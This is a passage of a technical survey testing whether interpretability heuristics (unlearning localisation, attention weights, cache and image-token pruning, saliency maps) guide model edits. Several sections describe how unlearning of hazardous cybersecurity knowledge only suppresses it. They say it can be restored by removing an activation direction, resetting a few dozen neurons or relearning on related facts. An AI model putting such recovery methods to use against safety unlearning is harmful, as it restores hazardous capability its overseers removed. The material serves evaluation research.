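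In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison. Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies one column of $W_2$ by its activation and adds the result to the output. They called this column a value vector and used it as their unit of selection. (In ROME, "value" means the whole output, the sum of these contributions.) They taught two language models 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget a tenth of them.

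Stronger forgetting usually costs some retention, so they measured the whole trade-off as unlearning went on. Their score is the area under a curve that plots forgetting against retention, and higher is better. The test of memory behind it, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest. They used three published heuristics to choose the top 10% of value vectors and compared them with a random 10%:

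| Value vectors changed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Chosen by Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

The random choice did best on both models, though its lead over WAGLE on Llama is within the variation between random draws. Lee and colleagues also had to adapt WAGLE, which normally selects single weights, and MemFlex, which normally selects LoRA modules, so the test may underrate both.

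To rule out the possibility that the heuristics had pointed to the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then unlearned the forget set twice, once in those vectors and once in an equally large random set of other vectors. This makes the interpretive claim true by construction, so the experiment tests only the design assumption.

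Knowing the true location hardly helped. It did better in nine of 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning objectives, two models and two measures. No difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five runs per condition could miss a small advantage, but not a large, consistent one. Lee and colleagues then replaced the usual objectives with a more direct one, which trained each MLP layer to reproduce its outputs from before the model had learned the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones.

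### What a drop in accuracy measures

Researchers usually measure unlearning by how far accuracy falls on questions about the forgotten material. Extraction strength is a stricter measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

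The benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

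The report describes two ways in which the knowledge stayed hidden. In the models that looked most successful on the standard test, cybersecurity text acts like a trigger that disrupts the internal computation. For two of the unlearning methods that had this effect, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In other models, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and is then suppressed near the output. In these models, unlearning had increased the activity of a group of neurons that are active on all text by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of hundreds with one method. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some right answers back to first place.

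A fall in accuracy is therefore limited evidence of where knowledge is stored. An answer depends on a chain of steps from stored knowledge to output, and damage to any step lowers the score. If a developer applies unlearning to a located set of weights and accuracy falls to chance, those weights may have held the knowledge, or they may only have been a convenient place to block it from reaching the output. Ranking localisation heuristics by the same score could even favour those that find weights where blocking is easy.

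If changing a few dozen neurons restores an answer, it is just as unsafe to infer that those neurons store it. They probably carry the block on the answer instead. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

A better test is to try to get the knowledge back. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which changed questions and strategic prompts revealed more than the standard tests had. Deeb and Roger developed a stricter version in 2024. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then test it on others that can't be inferred from them. If the model recovers those other facts, it must still have held them. According to their abstract,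 this method recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

### Evidence that the kind of localisation matters

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, applied this relearning test to localised methods, and their results support localisation. But they agree with Hase and colleagues about heuristics that measure only effects on the output, such as causal tracing. Training the components that these heuristics select often worked no better than training the whole model. Their explanation is that such heuristics tend to pick components that extract a fact and format it as an answer, so if the fact is still in the residual stream, the model can extract it by another route.

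Guo and colleagues therefore targeted an earlier stage, the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject and add them to the stream. To find these layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes from the activations at every layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to make the model give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model, random components, and layers chosen by causal tracing, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal for the localised and random choices.

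Guo and colleagues made the edits using one sentence format and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully, and their accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher than that of any other edits. When the edited models were retrained on half of the forgotten athletes, those edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half, compared with about 20% for those edited in the lookup layers. Classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the causal-tracing models.

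The advantage was not uniform. When the task was to change every athlete in a sport, most choices of components did about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the athletes edited individually, because the other facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn wherever the edit was made. Still, in tests on three models, the components chosen by the heuristic clearly outperformed random components of the same size.

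It doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues. They drew both their true and random vectors from all the model's layers. Their experiment compares some vectors with others of the same kind, and does not test whether lookup layers are a better target than extraction layers. They also did not try to make the models relearn.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined a known location with an attempt at recovery. They continued pretraining two models on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal data, and let each group of people's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They could then check whether an unlearning method had changed the weights that held the data. On their scale, 0.5 means the changes had no relation to the true location and 1 means perfect precision. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515,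 although it was very good at suppressing the answers.

They also gave plain gradient difference the true location. It reached 0.915, forgot about as well as the best existing method, and leaked the fewest addresses after further fine-tuning on other people's data. But the best existing method resisted this attack equally well for numerical data such as phone numbers. The methods also differ in their training objectives, so the result is weaker evidence that location matters than a comparison with a random mask would be.

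AlphaEdit, one of the methods that did poorly, normally uses causal tracing to choose its layers. Boglioni and colleagues didn't run a trace for it and instead tested it on early-to-middle layers taken from earlier work.

Both known-location experiments used artificially planted knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store a memory in any compact location, in which case even a perfect heuristic would find little.

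### Fine-tuning a located band of layers

The same assumption appears when the aim is to correct a habit. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied simple language-model agents that kept asking for clarification when a request was already clear. They found a band of layers where changing the activations could reverse the decision to ask. Then they trained two LoRAs on the same corrections, one confined to the band and one covering all layers.

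They fixed the pass criteria before any run. An edited model had to need at most half as many interventions from a simulated overseer, and at most half the overseer's total burden, which also counts time spent watching. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 justified clarifying questions, and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability. Each run repeated the whole procedure with fresh data:

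| Model | Located band: runs passed | All layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training all layers passed in 9 of 13 runs, and training the band passed in 4. On Qwen the band was clearly better, because training all layers also removed 11 to 14 justified questions. On gemma the band was worse, because the model trained there stopped asking questions altogether and acted on all 100 truly ambiguous requests. Phi-4's results depend partly on the threshold, which required a 50% cut in the overseer's burden. Its three band runs cut that burden by 28%, 49.5% and 72%, and total failures fell by at least 61% in each.

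The two LoRAs differ in size as well as location. Qwen's band had 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for all layers, so the smaller update may partly explain its success. Size certainly mattered on gemma. With three layers, the model could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to ask when a request was ambiguous.

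Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would benefit from the narrower edit. Their first rule used the geometry of the activations. After it failed on OLMo-3, they tried a second based on the depth of the located band. Phi-4 contradicted both. They then stopped, as they had agreed beforehand, rather than fit a third rule to the same five models. For a new model, a developer would have to train both versions to find out which works better.

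## Attention weights as a measure of which tokens matter

Attention weights are used to identify important parts of the input, whereas causal tracing and knowledge neurons point to places inside a model. The weights seem to require no extra work, because the model already computes them. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their attention weights and presented the result as an explanation of the model's prediction. In 2019, experiments in two papers cast doubt on this practice, and a third paper defended part of it. A few years later, engineers began using the same weights to decide which tokens a model could discard to save memory and time.

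### What the weight leaves out

An attention head uses three matrices to turn each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query of token $t$ and the key of token $i$ determines the attention weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, and the value $v_i$ is the information that token $i$ supplies. With $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors,

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

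The head's output $o_t$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, and another matrix maps this sum into the residual stream. In a model that generates text from left to right, the sum includes only the values for token $t$ and the tokens before it.

Each term of a head's output is an attention weight multiplied by a value vector, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds very little. The value vector is also computed from the residual stream, so if a head in a late layer gives "Needle" a weight of 0.4, that weight applies to a vector that may hold information about everything before "Needle" in the sentence.

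The interpretive claim is that the tokens with the largest attention weights matter most to the output. Designers who accept this claim assume that a method can discard the tokens with the smallest weights and lose little.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the claim that attention weights measure which tokens matter. Their models classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Most were bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, which the model uses to make its prediction.

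Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with the gradient, which indicates how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and with the change in output when the word is missing. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the missing-word measure. On messages about hockey or baseball, the average τ with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

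Agreement was much stronger in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. For film reviews, τ rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the weaker agreement, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested the expectation that different attention weights lead to different predictions. The researchers kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed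 that probability by a median of only 0.006.

However, changing the attention weights did change the prediction when a model recognised from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few specific words indicated the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that neither comparison measure is a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words can lower τ by adding noise.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. This test is narrower because it covers only the vectors that enter the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words.

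Deleting one sentence at a time gave some support to attention weights as a measure of importance. In models that attended to whole sentences, deleting the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than deleting a random one. But deleting the top-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of texts on each of four datasets. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to evidence for a class often appearing in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the decision.

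Serrano and Smith then deleted items from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients generally needed fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts on which gradients did better outnumbered those on which attention did better by at least 1.6 to 1. Without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

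### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights directly and separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. The model reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens in their data, to a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to produce the same number.

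Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the models needed attention at all. They retrained them with every weight fixed to the same value, which is a trivial baseline in the sense used here. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
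| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last two tasks, learned attention added so little that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks. Shuffling the weights of a layer that the model hardly needs doesn't show whether attention explains predictions elsewhere.

For the remaining tasks, "Attention is not not Explanation" trained models to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. Their F1 scores matched those of the original models, and their attention differed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. But training a whole model allowed much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search, which treated each text separately, and it produced less extreme alternatives.

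Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and combines the words using weights from another model. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The corresponding scores on the diabetes task were 0.753, 0.404 and 0.503. On the anaemia task, however, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones. In most cases, then, training had given the original weights information about which words were useful.

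Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if a person finds it a sensible account of the prediction, and faithful if it describes how the model actually reached the prediction. Several plausible explanations can coexist, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the alternative models were a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

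The 2019 experiments mostly used small recurrent networks with one or two attention layers. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to use attention in transformers, whose many layers give information more chances to mix. They wanted to learn how models represent abstraction, for instance by looking for heads that connect "Labradoodle" with "dog". This works only if the vector at the position of "dog" still represents that word in later layers.

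They traced the residual stream and found that each position soon held a mixture of information from several others. By the middle layers, a token's vector pointed in a substantially different direction from its starting vector. They then shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the scores used to compute the attention weights, and swapped positions. The attention maps still looked linguistically structured after these changes, so that appearance gives little reason to trust the original maps.

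The paper reports these attention results without numbers, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. A change of direction also doesn't prove that information about the original word is lost, because later layers may still be able to read it from the new vector. Causal tracing gives a more concrete example of the same problem. The activation at the last token of "The Space Needle" helps to recover a fact about the whole name, not the word "Needle".

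Abdelhalim and colleagues found a similar problem with a second heuristic, which predicts human-written properties of a word from its starting vector. When they replaced the words' correct categories with random ones, the prediction score on one dataset fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The score evidently depended more on the structure of the dataset than on what the words meant.

### Attention as a rule for freeing memory

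A language model writes one token at a time, and at every step each attention head needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The software stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of texts the model handles at once. In an example from *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a model with 30 billion parameters needs a 180-gigabyte cache to process 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

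H2O, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, limits the cache to a fixed number of tokens. For each token $i$ it keeps a running total of the attention that the token has received up to step $t$:

$$S_i^{(t)} = \sum_{j=i}^{t} \alpha_{j,i}$$

The cache holds the most recent tokens and those with the highest attention totals, which Zhang and colleagues call heavy hitters. When a new token arrives and the cache is full, H2O removes a token with a low total. Suppose there is room for three tokens, and after the fourth step the third has the lowest total. H2O deletes that token's key and value, so the head can't retrieve them if later text makes the token relevant.

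Zhang and colleagues had reasons to expect that keeping the tokens with the highest attention totals would work. In the OPT models they examined, more than 95% of the attention weights in almost every layer were below 1% of the largest weight in the same row. A few tokens, which they called heavy hitters, collected much of the total attention, and masking them drastically reduced accuracy. Totals based only on past attention worked as well as totals that included attention from later tokens, which would not be available in practice. With a fifth of the tokens kept as heavy hitters, H2O processed up to 29 times as much text per second as two existing systems and up to 3 times as much as a third.

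H2O appeared four years after the dispute over attention as explanation. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) write in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* that all previous methods for shrinking the cache had relied on attention alone, even though researchers had widely questioned it as a measure of importance. They add that the choice was reasonable, because training a separate predictor of importance for a large model is expensive.

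Jain and Wallace's 2019 doubts about whether attention identifies the words responsible for a prediction don't transfer directly to the cache either. H2O relies on the weaker assumption that a head's output changes little when the head can no longer reach certain stored vectors. This can be true even if the vector stored at "Needle" no longer represents the word "Needle". A weight close to zero also limits what a token can add to the head's weighted sum, unless its value vector is very large.

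Guo and colleagues included StreamLLM as a baseline, which always keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. With half the cache available, H2O did better than StreamLLM on 15 of 16 long-text tasks using LLaMA2-7B-chat. So for text, past attention seems to be a better guide to which tokens to keep than position alone.

### A large weight on a small vector

The score still leaves out the value vectors. Suppose token A has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector with a norm, or length, of 0.1. Token B has a weight of 0.2 and a norm of 2. Their contributions to the head's output have these sizes:

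$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$$

Token B contributes nearly seven times as much as token A, although A has three times the attention weight. A rule based on attention weight alone would discard B first.

Guo and colleagues found that in most heads of LLaMA2-7B-chat, two tokens near the start of the text received very high attention while their value vectors had norms close to zero. One was the marker that begins the text, and the other was often the first full stop or line break. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

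Guo and colleagues therefore multiplied the attention score by the norm of the value vector:

$$I_i^{(t)} = S_i^{(t)} \cdot \lVert v_i \rVert_1$$

The norm here is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. With half the cache, the new score beat H2O on 12 of 16 tasks for each of two models. It beat Scissorhands, a similar method that counts only recent attention, on 13 tasks for one model and 14 for the other. Many of the differences were small. Among the larger ones, the score of Vicuna-7B on one question-answering task rose from 32.99 to 36.94, compared with 39.25 for the full cache.

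However, contribution to the output is not quite the same as the damage done by deletion. When a token leaves the cache, the remaining weights have to add up to 1 again. If A goes, they all grow by a factor of $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$, and B's contribution jumps from 0.4 to 1. If B goes, the others grow by a factor of only 1.25. With the other values and the relative weights unchanged, the formula for the head's output implies that deleting token $i$ changes the output $o$ by

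$$o_{\text{after}} - o = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

For an attention sink, $v_i$ is nearly zero and $\alpha_i$ is large, so deleting it inflates the whole output. Guo and colleagues knew of this danger and made their method keep the first few tokens whatever their score. A sink's low contribution score correctly reflects how little information it supplies, but its high attention weight correctly indicates that removing it is harmful. Some of the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw after masking heavy hitters may have come from this rescaling of the output rather than from lost information.

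Later methods differ on whether to include value vectors when scoring tokens. *SelKV* (2026) builds on the work of Guo and colleagues and ranks tokens by their contribution, because a heavily attended token may carry a value vector close to zero. *DepthKV* (2026) uses H2O's score both with and without the values. *KVCompose* (2025) found in experiments that attention alone was a reliable criterion for its own way of merging tokens, even though it reports that value norms vary by a factor of up to about 100. *R-KV* (2025) also estimates importance from attention, based on the intuition that tokens with more attention contribute more.

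### Discarding parts of a picture

Long inputs are also a problem for models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5 turns one picture into 576 tokens, usually many more than the question contains. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured attention in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 pairs of pictures and texts. After the second layer, image tokens received very little attention, although they made up 64% of the input, while the system prompt, a block of general instructions, received 85% of all attention.

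Chen and colleagues note that the system prompt carries very little meaning despite receiving a lot of attention, which could have been a reason not to treat attention as importance. To explain this pattern, they proposed that the first two layers gather the relevant information from the image into a few "anchor" tokens outside it, and that later layers read it from there. They inferred that the image tokens contribute little after the first two layers, so the model could drop many of them.

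The FastV method ranks the image tokens at a chosen layer by the average attention they receive and removes a chosen percentage from the bottom of the ranking, so later layers process only the rest. This reduces computation in both the attention and MLP parts of every later layer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, removing half the image tokens after layer 2 reduced computation by about 45% without lowering average performance.

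That result supports the performance claim at this setting, but it doesn't justify how the tokens were chosen. If the first two layers have moved the useful information elsewhere, it should hardly matter which image tokens remain, and keeping a random half might work just as well.

### Random tokens do better

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the comparison with random selection, which they say most earlier work had skipped. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight benchmarks and expressed the average result as a percentage of the score with all 576 tokens. "Pooling" in the table means averaging neighbouring image tokens, and SparseVLM is another method that selects tokens by attention:

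| How the image tokens were reduced | 75% removed | 88.9% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| FastV within windows | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV reversed, keeping the least-attended tokens | 70.8% | 61.8% |

FastV did worse than random choice by 5.2 percentage points at the milder setting and by 10.9 at the stricter one. The gap varied between benchmarks. With 75% of the tokens removed, FastV scored 71.8 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, while random choice scored 79.4. On TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, FastV did better, scoring 53.6 to random choice's 51.7.

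To find out why, Wen and colleagues examined which tokens FastV kept in 8,910 examples from POPE. Image tokens enter the model in a fixed order, with those from the bottom of the picture last. These last tokens received much higher attention than the others, and FastV kept them far more often, a pattern Wen and colleagues call position bias. If the part of the picture needed to answer a question is near the top, FastV may have discarded most of its tokens.

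Wen and colleagues describe FastV's score as the attention that image tokens receive from the last input token, whereas Chen and colleagues describe it as an average over all tokens. This difference could affect how much the score favours late positions, so the finding applies most directly to the version that Wen and colleagues tested.

The windowed variant in the table tests whether position bias caused the loss. It divides the image tokens into windows and keeps a fixed number from each, still choosing by attention within the window, so every part of the picture remains represented. If position bias was the cause, this variant should recover much of the loss. It did, beating ordinary FastV by 3.4 points at the milder setting and 9.0 at the stricter one, which closed most of the gap between FastV and random choice in both cases.

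It still ended up almost two points behind random choice. Once the tokens covered the picture more evenly, choosing among them by attention brought no advantage on average. This is the more damaging result for the design assumption, because the method has no obvious bias left to correct.

Keeping tokens from all parts of the image isn't enough for every task. Wen and colleagues removed 77.8% of the image tokens on benchmarks where the model must draw a box around a named object. The model kept less than a quarter of its original performance with all three selection methods: 23.2% with random choice, 20.2% with windowed FastV and 18.8% with ordinary FastV.

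A score that rates tokens one at a time can also rank duplicates highly. Two neighbouring tokens from the same patch of sky may both score well even though the second adds almost nothing to the first. Wen and colleagues combined FastV's attention score with a measure of redundancy and varied the balance between them. Performance on POPE fell from 82.8 with redundancy alone to 71.8 with attention alone. On a set of science questions, changing the balance affected performance by less than one point.

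### Equally good sets with few tokens in common

In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) asked whether a correct set of important image tokens exists. They compared selecting tokens by attention with selecting them by diversity, which favours tokens that differ from one another and relate to the question. On MMBench, a test of general picture understanding, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 61.3 with 64 tokens chosen by attention and 61.2 with 64 chosen by diversity.

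Song and colleagues divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in at least one set and found an overlap of 0.22, which means the sets shared about 23 of their 64 tokens. Two random sets of this size would share about 7, so the methods agree more than chance, but most of the tokens that one method treats as important are missing from the other's set.

A list of the most attended tokens is a poor guide to which tokens the model needs, because many different sets of tokens would be sufficient. The same redundancy kept most model decisions unchanged when Serrano and Smith deleted the most attended sentence, and it helps explain why a random selection can perform so well.

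However, the choice of set does affect the answers to some questions. On GQA, a benchmark about objects and their relations in a picture, Song and colleagues' own method scored 58.7 when it used only diversity and 56.0 when it used only attention. One version was right and the other wrong on 13.4% of the questions. Two runs that both used attention differed in this way on only 2.4%, so attention and diversity preserve different information.

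Song and colleagues also found that attention can change when the content of a picture doesn't. They altered the colour of the padding around pictures, added slight noise or changed the resolution. Tokens on meaningful regions, such as the players and the ball in a sports photograph, kept their high attention. Attention to less informative regions fluctuated and was sometimes high. They measured each token's instability as the standard deviation of its attention across the altered pictures, divided by the mean.

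Then they removed tokens with stable or unstable attention, choosing the two groups so that their average attention was similar. Removing the unstable ones did less harm. When few tokens could remain, it did less harm than even removing the tokens with the lowest attention. The stability of a token's attention therefore helps predict how much the token matters, beyond what the size of the attention weight predicts. However, the measurements came from the separate network that encodes the picture, while FastV uses attention inside the language model, which may be more or less stable.

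### Where attention does help

Several of these experiments also show that attention contains information about tokens. When Wen and colleagues reversed FastV and kept the least-attended 25% of tokens, performance fell to 70.8%, far below both FastV and random choice. Position may again explain part of this drop, since the reversed ranking probably favours the opposite end of the picture.

Song and colleagues also found that deleting the image tokens with the most attention lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score more than deleting random ones. The model scored 61.9 with all its image tokens, 58.5 without the 128 that had the most attention, and 61.4 without a random 128. When only 64 tokens remained, it scored 38.7 after deletion by attention and 55.2 after random deletion.

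These results are consistent with random selection working well. Deleting all the highly attended tokens removes useful information, but keeping only those tokens can leave out large parts of the image or retain many near-duplicates. A random set includes some highly attended tokens and many others. Evidence that attention identifies valuable tokens therefore isn't enough to justify keeping only the highest-ranked ones.

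Attention should also be more useful when the question determines which part of the input matters. Wen and colleagues used a search task in which the model has to find the right picture among several and decide whether it contains a certain object. With three pictures to search and 77.8% of the image tokens removed, FastV scored 58.3, while choosing tokens at random scored 55.6. A version of FastV that could not use the question's text scored 55.8, which suggests that FastV's advantage came from using that text.

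The advantage was modest, and random choice did slightly better when there were only two pictures. With ten, the model scored only 53.5 even with all its tokens, close to chance on a yes-or-no question, so the harder versions of the task leave little room for differences between methods. When the model received only the right picture, SparseVLM, which also uses the text, scored 81.3 against FastV's 76.3.

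FastV also does well on a newer model if it doesn't have to remove too many image tokens. Song and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which used 1,296 image tokens. With 512 left, FastV kept 99.1% of the original performance, slightly more than the three existing diversity-based methods they compared it with. With 256 left it kept 96.1%, and with 128 it kept 87.3%, the lowest of the group. At every setting, it beat those three methods on questions about text in images, which is consistent with its small lead on such questions in LLaVA.

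The score of 99.1% strongly supports the performance claim at a mild setting. It is less clear whether the score is due to selecting tokens by attention, because the comparison did not include random selection, and most of the methods that selected tokens in other ways scored within a point of FastV.

Ranking tokens by attention weights can also make the speedup smaller than the saved computation suggests. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute a head's output without storing the full table of weights, but FastV and SparseVLM need that table to rank the tokens. They must therefore use slower attention in the layers where they select tokens, one layer for FastV and four for SparseVLM. Wen and colleagues reduced the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 2,880 to 320 and timed a full benchmark run, which took 36 minutes with the original model. FastV cut the theoretical computation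 to 12.8% of the original, but the run still took 18 minutes. SparseVLM cut it to 15.6%, and the run took 23 minutes.

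## Saliency maps as training signals

Serrano and Smith found that gradients usually ranked parts of a text better than attention weights did. Many saliency maps also use gradients. Researchers first used these maps to inspect trained models and later made them part of training. If a model's map highlights regions that people consider irrelevant, the training procedure penalises the model until the map changes. This works as intended only if changing the map also changes what the model relies on.

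### From gradients to maps

An image classifier computes a score for each class. If $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ on the picture $x$, the gradient saliency map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. If the score were $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the entries would be 3 and 0.1. A neural network's gradient varies from picture to picture and describes only the effect of very small changes. The gradient can be close to zero at an important pixel if the score has levelled off there.

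Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have developed many variants:

- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards from the output, layer by layer, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. The maps look cleaner, but they are no longer gradients of the score.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a set of coarse grids $A^k$ that respond to different visual patterns. It averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, and the map is the positive part of $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$.
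- Integrated gradients applies the calculation behind Dai and colleagues' neuron scores to pixels. It multiplies the average gradient between a baseline, such as a black picture, and the actual picture by the difference between the two.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing useful

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In their first test, they randomised a trained network layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network could not have learned any real relation between pictures and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

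Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the first test, their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. Such a map can look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

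With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the map's entries soon bore no relation to the original signs. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the bird's visibility to the multiplication by the input, which keeps the image visible even when the gradient is random.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the first test. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object in each image. A network with random weights may therefore respond to the digit, and a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit too. The two networks' maps can then look alike even if the method depends on the model.

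They therefore designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each input combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. For the trained network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, they highlighted both photographs, so guided backpropagation passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a useful map must depend on the model, but they worry that the test is too weak to distinguish between methods.

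In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the test to rank methods. They proved that a common measure of similarity between maps gives its best possible scores to maps of random noise, which favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. They also pointed out that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map will leave the grass blank before and after randomisation.

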